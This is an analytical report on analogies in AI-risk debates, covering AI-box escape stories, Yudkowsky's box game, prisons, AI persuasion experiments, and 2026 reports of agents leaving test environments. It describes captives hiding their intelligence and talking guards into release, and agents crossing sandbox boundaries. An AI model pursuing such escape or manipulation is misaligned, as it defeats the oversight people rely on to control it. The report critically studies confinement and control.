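Cegłowski's point about understanding has a different problem. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, while humans have no writing by cats to learn from. This doesn't prove that the models understand people well, but it makes our poor understanding of cats a weak guide to what the models will understand about us.

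*AGI Analogies* (2018) offers a counter-analogy, also about cats. Two cats agree to sit still whatever happens, but a human makes them break the agreement with a laser pointer. They chase the dot without recognising it as an attack, and no cat would have thought of inventing a laser. The essay concludes that a far more intelligent machine might manipulate us in ways we wouldn't recognise as manipulation.

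Both stories are realistic. The laser pointer works because cats have an urge to chase small moving things, which humans have learned to trigger. Getting a cat into a carrier is hard because the cat dislikes it. Choosing between the stories requires knowing whether people have urges that a machine could trigger as reliably, and we can't learn that from cats. The essay suggests that the human equivalent of the laser pointer might be a long sequence of vowels, but offers no evidence that such a sequence exists.

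Its other example is cattle, which get food and shelter from humans because humans like to eat them. No human in their position would have thought of this method, but the cattle didn't think of it either. They changed another species' behaviour without a plan, so the example has little to do with the power of intelligence.

### A physicist among cats

Reversing the roles makes it easier to see what determines the outcome of these stories. Suppose cats run the world and hold a human physicist captive. This is a constructed variant of Cegłowski's story, not a published argument. The most similar published works are boxing stories, such as *That Alien Message* by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and *The AI-box for hunter-gatherers*, in which a group wonders whether it can keep watch on an outsider who is cleverer than its members.

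In one version the cats never communicate with the physicist. They push food through a hatch and keep the door locked from the outside. She understands far more about the world than they do, but she will starve if they stop bringing food.

In another version the cats can read, and they keep her because she answers their questions. Some are greedy, some are in debt, and a few feel sorry for her. She has years to get to know them. She needs only one cat to lift the latch, and sooner or later she may find one who will do it in return for a better way of catching fish.

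If two cats check every message the physicist sends, the door needs several keys, and another physicist replaces her every week, she can still talk, but her prospects of getting out are much worse.

She is equally intelligent in all three versions, so her intelligence can't explain why the outcomes differ. The versions differ in whether she can talk to her captors, whether any of them would gain by helping her, how long she has, how many cats have to make a mistake, and what she can reach. These are much the same features as in the table. The storyteller chooses each of them and so largely determines the outcome.

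The story also depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. Real cats couldn't build a locked room, so the storyteller has to make them more capable and decide by how much. The human is also many times heavier than a cat, so a reader may picture her kicking down the door, which takes strength rather than intelligence. And we assume she wants to leave because we would, but anyone who claims an AI system would want to escape has to argue for that separately.

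### The gorilla comparison

People who are worried about AI often prefer to talk about gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival depends mostly on what humans do. They argue that our future would likewise depend on machines more intelligent than us. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* makes a similar point about chimpanzees. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite the limits on human power, so an AI system wouldn't have to be all-powerful to have one over us.

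The gorilla comparison avoids the main weakness of the cat argument, because humans endanger gorillas without having to persuade them of anything. They do it largely by clearing forests for purposes that have nothing to do with gorillas. The Australian farmers also affected the emus incidentally, attracting them by clearing land and supplying water.

It is less clear how much of humans' power over other animals comes from individual intelligence. One unarmed person in a forest could not overpower a gorilla, and Einstein's intelligence would not let him control an unwilling cat. Humans are powerful because many of them share language, tools and knowledge that earlier generations built up. MIRI allows for this by crediting "accumulated knowledge" as well as intelligence. The comparison is therefore between gorillas and human civilisation, and it applies to AI only if AI systems can pool their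 abilities on a similar scale. Gray expects them to do this better than people, since a new copy needs no training and whatever one copy learns can be passed to all the others.

People build AI systems, test them and decide how much access to give them, which gorillas never did with humans. This difference clearly matters to the analogy because people can use their position to keep control. If they gave up that position, or if the systems became able to resist correction, the comparison would be much closer.

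The gorilla comparison supports the conditional claim that if AI systems came to exceed humanity's combined abilities and acted on goals of their own, our future would depend on those goals. It doesn't show that either condition will be met. It also doesn't show that the result would be extinction, since the number of mountain gorillas has risen in recent decades because people protect them. The gorillas still depend on people's willingness to keep doing so.

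Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) use the gorilla differently in *The Digital Gorilla*, where it stands for AI itself, a large presence in the room that policymakers ignore. They argue that the law should treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses. Because this gorilla is powerful while the one in the earlier analogy is at our mercy, an argument that switched between them would fail the test of a consistent mapping.

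### Conitzer's ants

Gorillas never had any say in what humans want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve the ants' interests, as the ants themselves understand them, and he writes seven short memoirs by those humans.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, but they never take up science and have no idea what to do when a disease strikes. In the second, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to kill more. The ants would be horrified if they understood this, but they have no concept of an anteater farm and nobody can explain it to them.

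The later memoirs describe other arrangements, each with a drawback. Humans who are allowed only to give information can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection. Humans who are allowed only to do things that ants recognise can lead a sick ant away from the colony, but can't use an antifungal. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides, after some controversy, that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

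Conitzer has a good reason for using an analogy here. No human can give an example of an option that no human could conceive, so he has to use one that humans can conceive but other animals can't. A spoof research paper credited to a mouse named King does the same. Its mice worry about how to keep human hunter-gatherers motivated to give them surplus food, and it doesn't occur to them that humans might have other projects.

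Conitzer acknowledges that his analogy is imperfect, because ants could never have brought this situation about, and because humans and ants both evolved, whereas people build AI. He replies that he is asking only what success would look like, not how to achieve it. His reply seems right for that purpose.

A more serious difference is that people, unlike ants, can learn what a fungus is from an explanation. The memoirs depend on the weaker side never being able to understand. Conitzer considers whether even a superintelligent system might be only somewhat ahead of us, so that people could still contribute to decisions with enough effort and help. He doubts it, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. But they can still use the theory to predict experiments and design devices, and they can tell when a prediction fails. People might be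 able to judge some of a machine's proposals by their results in the same way, although that would help little if a bad result were irreversible.

### Experiments on persuasion

The cat argument depends on the assumption that a machine limited to words would have trouble getting people to do things. Nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence, but researchers have tested this narrower assumption on a large scale.

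Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each model had instructions to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved participants an average of about 9 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They moved people 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message written by the same model.

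The models persuaded people by ordinary means. They were 27% more persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, and ten times as much computation in training added about 1.6 points. The models relied on a large number of claims, many of them false, and the study found no hidden trigger that works on people as a laser pointer works on a cat. The researchers estimated that a system set up for maximum persuasion would move people by about 16 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

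*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

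The debaters took a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but the advantage clearly came from how much the AI could write in the time available.

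This result is a problem for both sides of the argument about cats. Talking works much better on people than Cegłowski's story suggests, as Gray said it would. But with the same number of words and the same amount of time, the AI systems were about as good as a very good human, so they didn't win through a deeper understanding of their audience.

Changing an opinion is also different from changing what someone does, and Hawking needed the cat to get into the carrier. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured action by asking people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.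 The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI was mainly getting willing people to act, which is easier than getting an unwilling cat into a carrier.

In one of the experiments with human rivals, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

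These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was undetectable. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody asked them to give up much. Even so, among those who had opposed their assigned position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

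How much this matters for controlling an AI system depends on whom the system has to persuade. If it can approach thousands of people and needs help from only one, even a low success rate could be enough, and it might offer to pay. But an average taken from paid volunteers is a poor guide to its chances of persuading a particular person who has been told to refuse.

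## What do stories about prisoners and trapped minds show about confining an AI?

People who propose boxing an AI usually want its developers to keep it on sealed hardware, with a text channel to them as its only connection, until they are sure it is safe. They need the channel because a system that can't tell anyone anything is useless. The standard objection, which Yudkowsky summarized in 2002 as "Humans are not secure," is that confinement then depends on whoever reads the messages, and a clever enough system could persuade that person to release it.

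The objection usually comes with a story in which the reader, or the whole human race, is the captive.

### The captives

In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a short story about a prisoner in reply to Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine AIs, examine their results and use them safely. In the passage, which satchlj quotes in *satchlj's Shortform*, you are locked in your home with limited access to the outside. Your masters think a million times slower than you do, so ten years of your planning take about five minutes of their time. Vinge had "little doubt" that within some years you could offer them helpful advice that would incidentally set you free.

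The captives in *That Alien Message*, a story from 2008, don't know at first that they are captives. They live on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. They stop after about seven weeks, having delivered 4,194,304 bits, which people arrange as a picture of 256 rows and 512 columns. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. Physicists decide that the pictures show objects in five-dimensional space and work out roughly how those objects move. Thousands of years later, people can see tentacled creatures trying to teach them the word "rock". They also conclude that their own universe is a simulation running on the creatures' computer.

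The humans hide how intelligent they are, persuade the creatures to give them internet access, and get free without the creatures ever suspecting anything. From the creatures' first words to the end, the story spans three of the creatures' days, which is half a billion years for the humans.

The physicist Max Tegmark imagines a disease that has killed everyone over five except you, in a passage from his 2017 book *Life 3.0* quoted by the study-guide publisher SuperSummary. Kindergartners have locked you in a cell and told you to help humanity flourish. Explaining to them what to do would be "frustratingly inefficient", so you would probably look for a way out.

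Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, uses the jail to explain why a superintelligent system might want to leave, not whether it could. He warns against assuming that a machine would resent captivity, and his story doesn't depend on resentment, because the task the children set is enough reason to leave. He thinks the takeover scenarios in the same chapter mainly show that "we're pretty clueless about what will and won't happen".

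### What gets them out

The captives escape for different reasons.

| | Vinge's house | *That Alien Message* | Tegmark's jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | A million times the captors' | About 60 billion times the captors' | Ordinary human speed |
| Resources inside | One person | A planet of geniuses with their own computers and laboratories | One adult |
| Guards | Slow, and willing to take advice | Slow, dull and unsuspecting | No older than five |
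| Information inside | Limited contact with the outside | Pictures of the captors' world, later their internet | An adult's knowledge of the world |

The figure of 60 billion comes from dividing half a billion years by three days. At that rate, a sentence that takes one of the creatures three seconds to say lasts almost 6,000 years for the humans. If the humans thought only a hundred times faster than their captors, they would have had ten months for the whole project. Speed helps real systems, as the persuasion experiments in the previous section showed, but no AI system has a speed advantage anywhere near this large.

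The humans in the story also have a universe to themselves. They can build computers, run experiments and argue for centuries without using any resources that the creatures would notice. An AI system runs on hardware that its developers pay for, so a long stretch of hidden thinking would use computing time that somebody could measure. Developers can also read at least part of what a system writes while it works on a problem. These differences matter because the humans succeed by planning in private for ages.

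The story also assumes that the captives would all cooperate. More than a hundred million people work on the escape in shifts, and over half a billion years none of them reveals it. Copies of a single AI system might cooperate better than people do, but they might not cooperate this well. These humans are also the first captives the creatures have dealt with, whereas developers will have seen many weaker systems before they build a superintelligence, and some of those will have misbehaved.

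Tegmark's prisoner relies on his guards being children and on everything he learned before they locked him up, rather than on extra speed or a laboratory. This makes him more like a language model, which has already learned a great deal about people from their writing. But the children badly need an adult and his task is to help them, so readers want him to get out. Developers would put a system in a box because they don't know whether it means well, and the story removes that doubt at the start.

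All three stories make it plausible that a box is poor protection if the captive can predict its guards and they take advice from it that they can't judge. None of the stories shows how large the gap in ability between captive and guards has to be, or whether anyone will build an AI that exceeds it.

### General relativity from a falling apple

One claim in *That Alien Message* is about real minds and real physics, so people can check it. The narrator says a superintelligence watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but relativity would be "under direct consideration". The superintelligence is Bayesian, meaning it gives every hypothesis a probability and revises it after each observation. If it needed so little data, keeping information out of the box would hardly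 limit it.

Measuring acceleration takes at least three frames. If the apple's height is x₁, x₂ and x₃ in successive frames a time t apart, its acceleration is (x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃)/t². At thirty frames a second, the apple falls about a centimetre further in the second interval than in the first, a difference a webcam can record.

titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, argues that the claim is wrong or at least misleading. He grants the system a lot. It could work out from two frames of a turning apple that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and from three frames that objects can accelerate. After that, each frame adds less. Frame 21 contains little that the first 20 did not.

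His main objection is that seeing something accelerate downwards is not the same as seeing masses attract each other. In Newton's theory, the attraction between small objects is so weak that two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against the theory to someone who has never heard of the Earth.

titotal works out the force for two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart. It comes to between 2 and 3 trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. He then makes a slip by giving the acceleration the same number as the force. Dividing the force by 0.1 kilograms makes the acceleration about ten times larger than he says. Left alone in empty space, the apples would meet after a little over a day, not his five days, and in ten seconds each would move about a nanometre,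 not a tenth of one. The correction doesn't rescue the webcam. In the fifteenth of a second that three frames take, each apple would move about a thousandth of the radius of a hydrogen atom.

Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century, but nobody would do that by accident. As titotal points out, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a purpose-built balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

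To explain the apple's fall by attraction, the system would have to suppose that something out of view is about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything on the screen and that its centre is millions of times further away. It could more simply suppose that the ground pulls everything down with a constant force, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Even if it guessed correctly that attraction was the cause, it couldn't tell from the video that attraction weakens with the square of the distance, because the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a fall of one metre.

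Relativity is harder still. The classic evidence for it includes Mercury's orbit, which turns faster than Newton's theory predicts by about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree (titotal uses an older estimate of 38). Astronomers needed long telescope records to detect this. They needed a solar eclipse to detect another effect, the sun's bending of passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. titotal also admits to playing a trick by using computer graphics for his essay's pictures of an apple and some grass. The software that made them contains neither theory of gravity.

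### The reply from simplicity

Defenders reply that titotal has refuted a stronger claim than the story makes. In the story, the mind considers relativity as a hypothesis but does not conclude that it is true. A mind could reach that hypothesis through mathematics alone. Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it. How seriously the mind then takes relativity depends on how simple the theory is.

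The story's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a way of reasoning that considers every hypothesis a computer could express. A hypothesis that takes L bits to write down starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves its weight. If relativity took ten bits more than Newton's theory, it would start with about a thousandth of that theory's weight. With a hundred bits more, its weight would be negligible by comparison. Defenders think the gap may be small, or may even favour relativity. Einstein's central equation is short once you have the mathematics of curved space, and Newton's theory may seem simpler only because people learn flat geometry first and don't count it as part of the theory.

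This answers one of titotal's arguments, that anybody simulating an apple would leave out relativity as a waste of computing time. Solomonoff induction weights hypotheses by how short they are to state, not by how long they take to run. But it requires infinite computing power, so a real machine may not be able to draw the same conclusions from three frames.

Bayes' rule makes it clearer what the two sides disagree about:

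P(relativity | frames) / P(Newton | frames) = [P(relativity) / P(Newton)] × [P(frames | relativity) / P(frames | Newton)]

For an apple falling near the ground, the two theories' predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam can detect. The last factor is therefore 1, and the odds between the theories are the same after the third frame as before the first. The frames can count against a world in which nothing accelerates, but they can't favour either theory over the other. If the system is considering relativity by then, it is because of mathematics it had already done. The story itself states the principle that a bit of data conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

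Einstein was in a better position because he knew how electricity and magnetism behave and that the speed of light is constant. Relativity is a natural next step from those facts.

A weaker version of the claim is plausible. A very capable mind might well think of relativity unprompted. The accelerating spaceship would be a good start, since Einstein built his theory on the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough region. But the mind couldn't tell from the apple which theory was true, so it couldn't rely on either to build anything. The humans in *That Alien Message* have the same problem. After thousands of years of pictures, they still don't fully know the creatures' physics, and they later learn much of it by reading about the creatures' experiments.

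Withholding information therefore limits a captive, however intelligent it is. As titotal says, this is less reassuring than it sounds, because any real system would have far more data than the one he describes. Language models are trained on physics textbooks. Developers who wanted to keep relativity from a system would have to exclude it before training, which would make the system much less useful.

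### Yudkowsky's box game

Some of the people Yudkowsky argued with said that nothing anyone typed could make them open the box. In 2002 he offered to test this. He would play the AI, the other person would play the gatekeeper, and they would type to each other for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still hadn't let him out, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum.

Yudkowsky's page about the game lists two sessions. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20. Both let him out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) adds three later sessions with people who offered him thousands of dollars if he succeeded. He won the first of these and lost the next two, which brought his record to three wins in five, and then stopped because he didn't like what losing did to him.

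He did worse with the later gatekeepers, who had real money to lose. The money may not be the reason, since he also thought these gatekeepers were curious rather than sincerely convinced that a box would hold. Five sessions are too few to show a pattern. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

Nobody else knows what the players wrote, because the rules forbid them to reveal anything but the result unless they both agree. Yudkowsky explains that he keeps the transcripts private because readers would tell themselves that they would have held out. This secrecy is a sensible way to unsettle people, but it makes the results poor evidence, because readers can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would apply to a real system or for one that only made sense in a game. Yudkowsky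 has said only that there was no special trick and that he did it "the hard way". Some people cite the results less carefully than Yudkowsky, who calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence".

People other than Yudkowsky have since won as the AI. One player describes losing in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Tuxedage, who found Yudkowsky's rules "lacking" and wrote his own changes to them, reports two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Such reports can't give a success rate, because players choose whether to play and whether to post about it.

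The rules also make the gatekeeper's job harder than it needs to be. A single gatekeeper decides whether to open the box, must keep talking, and may not consult anyone. If the gatekeeper tests something the AI has provided, the AI's player decides the result. These rules suit the claim Yudkowsky was disputing, that one determined person is enough to keep an AI confined, but no sensible laboratory would adopt them. Yudkowsky suggested variants for others to try, including a committee whose members must all agree to open the box, which resembles the door with several keys in the story of the physicist held by cats.

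If a person playing the AI can sometimes persuade a determined gatekeeper to release it, a system at least as persuasive could too, so "I would just say no" isn't an adequate safeguard. Yudkowsky's two losses show less, because a superintelligence might succeed where he failed. The game can't show how often a real guard would give in, because every gatekeeper knew that the AI was played by a man and that nothing terrible would follow from releasing it. Someone guarding a dangerous machine would have much more reason to refuse, although the machine might also have much more to offer.

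The persuasion experiments were larger and better controlled, but none of the participants had been ordered to refuse, so neither kind of evidence covers the most important case.

### Prisons

Sceptics have a real example in prisons, which hold intelligent people all the time. Some prisoners are cleverer than their guards, and prisoners usually outnumber the guards on duty, but most stay until their release.

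A prison doesn't need brilliant guards, because walls stop bodies, an escape would require several people and several locks to fail together, and the police look for anyone who gets out. Much of this has a counterpart in computing. Developers can use separate hardware, require several people to approve a connection, and have other programs monitor the system. The prison comparison is therefore a good argument against the idea that a cleverer captive always gets out. It is also a fair criticism of the box game, which leaves out nearly everything that makes a prison effective.

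The prison analogy is weaker as a reason to think that a box would hold a superintelligence. Guards and prisoners are all human, so their abilities are similar, and prison designers can learn from centuries of escapes by people much like the ones inside. Developers building the first box for a superintelligence would have no such history. They could practise on less capable systems and test the parts of the box separately, as engineers do with most dangerous machinery. This helps as long as the weaker systems are a good guide to the stronger one and the stronger one doesn't behave well merely because it recognises a test.

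Prisons also don't need anything from their prisoners, whereas developers build an AI system because they want its answers. A confined system is useful only if they act on some of those answers. A closer comparison would be a prisoner whose guards ask him for medical advice, run the programs he writes and let him manage their savings, all of which would make the prison less secure. The captors' reliance on their captive's advice is the part of Vinge's story that holds up best, because it doesn't depend on the captive thinking a million times faster than they do.

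The consequences of failure also differ. A country can tolerate a few prison escapes a year because the police catch most escapers and each one does limited harm. If an AI system could copy itself to other machines, a single escape might be impossible to reverse, so a success rate that would be excellent for a prison could be far too low for confining an AI.

Prisons and stories about trapped minds conflict less than they seem to, because they involve captives of different ability. Prisons show that several ordinary safeguards together can hold someone about as capable as the people who built them. In the stories, the captive is so much more capable than its captors that they can't understand what it is doing. Neither comparison can reveal how capable a particular AI system is, so anyone who wants to apply one has to find that out separately.

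### The agents that got out in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. So the confinement that developers use in practice can fail.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the agents got out through a path to the internet that people had left open by mistake, while the instructions told the models that there wasn't one. The company found no deliberate attempt to escape. For most of the time the models took the real systems they reached to be part of the exercise, although one older model carried on after recognising that they were real. No captive in the stories gets out without knowing it, and the agents also weren't superintelligent,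 had no aeons to plan, and didn't talk a guard into opening anything.

OpenAI's case is more like a breakout, but those models were apparently also trying to solve their test. Tegmark's point about motive fits better here than the stories' account of method. A system can have a reason to cross a boundary without wanting freedom, because its task may be easier on the other side.

The assumption that guards are careless was the best supported of those in the table. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but the company found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The creatures in *That Alien Message* fail to notice because their captives are brilliant at hiding, whereas the evidence of Anthropic's incidents was in the company's own transcripts.

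Anthropic says the incidents give it "cautious optimism" that tighter monitoring and controls, along with further work on alignment, can overcome this type of risk. A company is not the ideal judge of its own failures, and Anthropic was arranging for an outside organisation to review them. Its optimism is reasonable where someone forgot to close a way out. It is harder to justify in OpenAI's case, where the models found a way out that the developers hadn't known about, or for more capable systems that might find others.

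Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations into both cases, which could open as early as December. The EU's AI Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks properly.

The disclosures weaken the case for relying on a box, because they show that real boxes have gaps their builders don't know about. They don't confirm Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence would talk its way out, which nobody tested. Someone who designed a box based on the stories would focus on the person reading the AI's messages. In Anthropic's cases, the agents would have reached the internet even if that person had refused every request.

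## What can Einstein tell us about how AI will develop and behave?

How well a box contains an AI depends on how much more capable the AI is than its guards. People who argue about that gap often use Albert Einstein to measure it. Earlier examples in this report described him struggling with a cat, and a machine that might guess one of his theories from a falling apple. Yudkowsky also uses him as a point on a scale of intelligence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun cites him as evidence that brilliant people needn't want power, and Gray uses him as an example of a worker whom a computer could copy thousands of times.

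### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences) discusses a chart he often drew in lectures. It is a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein bunched near the left end, and the rest of the line extending to the right. He contrasts it with the scale some academics seem to have in mind, on which such figures are evenly spaced.

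He puts the two men so close together because their brains have the same parts and differ by little more than "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed when he saw the chart at a conference in 2006, saying Einstein should be way off on the right.

The idea that something could be more intelligent than Einstein is the easier part of the analogy to accept. In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski points out that a cheetah might have seemed the fastest thing possible until people built motorcycles. Nobody knows how far intelligence can extend beyond ours, and Yudkowsky admits that his examples, such as a brain the size of Jupiter, are science fiction.

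Yudkowsky's scale places an average person and Einstein close together, which implies that AI could pass from one level to the other quickly. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives an example in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, then on an evenly spaced scale it matches an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

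Alexander's single day is an illustration, but Yudkowsky said in his debate with the economist Robin Hanson that by a "fast" rise in capability he meant weeks or hours. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, quotes a popular version by the blogger Tim Urban, which adds that the system gets from the village idiot's level to Einstein's by improving itself. If that happened within days, people would have almost no time to study a system about as capable as themselves before they had to deal with one far beyond them.

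### From similar brains to quick progress

Yudkowsky's chart has no units. The distance between two points could be a difference in brain design, in performance, or in the effort needed to build a machine at each level of performance. His evidence is about brain design, but the forecast is about engineering effort, so the forecast also depends on the assumption that a small difference in design is easy for engineers to make.

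Grace (2015) disputes that assumption with a counter-analogy in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. In it, you have a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move, and you are building your own car, which is still slower than all of them. The similarity of the cars in the yard doesn't mean that yours will be fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour. The slow ones may be fast cars with broken fuel tanks, which someone could fix in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already in the car, whereas yours still needs that work. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the dead-human level long ago without moving quickly through the rest of the range.

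She suggests that harmful mutations may explain much of the variation in human intelligence. New ones appear in every generation as natural selection removes old ones, so the population always carries some. People would then differ in ability even if improving on the best human brain were very hard. This takes away the main reason for expecting AI to cross the human range quickly, though it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow.

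Alexander thinks mutations explain too little, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immense compared with the gap between that person and Einstein. He considers several other explanations for why machines might spend a long time in the human range.

One possible explanation for the very wide range of human ability in chess is that brains are built for other work. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second. A poor chess player may be using a superb brain about as inefficiently. Alexander sees a problem with this explanation. Driving relies on vision and movement, which brains are built for, yet self-driving cars had also stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

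He also considers that a machine might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average falls in the human range. That happens, but he finds it odd that the average falls there so often.

Alexander's last suggestion is that Hofstadter was right and the human range is huge. On an imaginary scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If engineers took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level and continued at the same rate, they would need more than 37 years to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Alexander doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because if evolution went so far beyond chimpanzees so quickly, intelligence may be easy to scale up once someone has the basic design.

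Which of two gaps is larger can depend on how they are measured. On one measure of brain size relative to body size, mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. A chimpanzee's score is five times a mouse's, and a human's is three times a chimpanzee's, so the gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger as a ratio. By subtraction, the gap between chimpanzee and human is larger, at 5 points compared with 2. Both calculations are valid, so a chart can't show that a gap is "tiny" unless we know what it measures.

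### How long machines have taken

Time is the natural unit for a forecast about engineering. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gathers evidence from fields in which machines have already crossed all or part of the human range. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion, and programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. Go programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). The group's other case studies put the time at over thirty years for English draughts and about twenty for the video game StarCraft (AI Impacts, 2020).

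Most of these are games, and other tasks vary more. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that image classifiers took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Systems that diagnose a diabetic eye disease took about ten years to get from just below expert level to expert level.

None of these crossings took days. AI Impacts cautions that past rates are a weaker guide if future progress happens differently, for example through systems that improve themselves.

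How fast progress looks also depends heavily on the starting point. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional Go player in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Alexander once cited those six months as support for Yudkowsky's chart. But in 1997 the best Go program had beaten an eleven-year-old who gave it a large handicap, and from there programs took almost twenty years to beat a champion.

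### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 someone wrote on X that the chart had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". This puzzled some readers, who had taken the chart to be about the vast space above Einstein, since no result from current systems is evidence about that. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant the time AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein".

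In his defence, he also said that the stretch made up less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. Seven per cent of 75 years is about five years. That is a short part of the field's history, but it is far longer than weeks or hours and gives developers time to test and retrain a great many systems. The chart therefore works better as a picture of history than as a warning that nobody would have time to react.

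Yudkowsky added that he had won a bet on the matter. He was presumably referring to a 2021 bet, listed by Longterm Wiki, with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Two systems reached that standard in the summer of 2025. But Yudkowsky had only committed to a probability above 16%, so he was less surprised than Christiano but did not necessarily predict the result.

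Some of his defenders blame the way developers train language models. They argue that the models quickly reach an ordinary standard by imitating human writing, but that further progress is harder because there is little writing by people like Einstein to imitate. The chart might still describe systems that learn differently, they add. They may be right, but their argument means giving up the chart as a forecast about the systems people have built.

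Results in mathematics allow a rough test of the forecast, but the starting point matters here too. Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of research-level problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. Almost nobody can solve a Tier 4 problem, so that system was already near the top of the human range. The time later systems took to go from 5% to nearly full marks would therefore measure only part of the crossing of that range, as AlphaGo's six months did.

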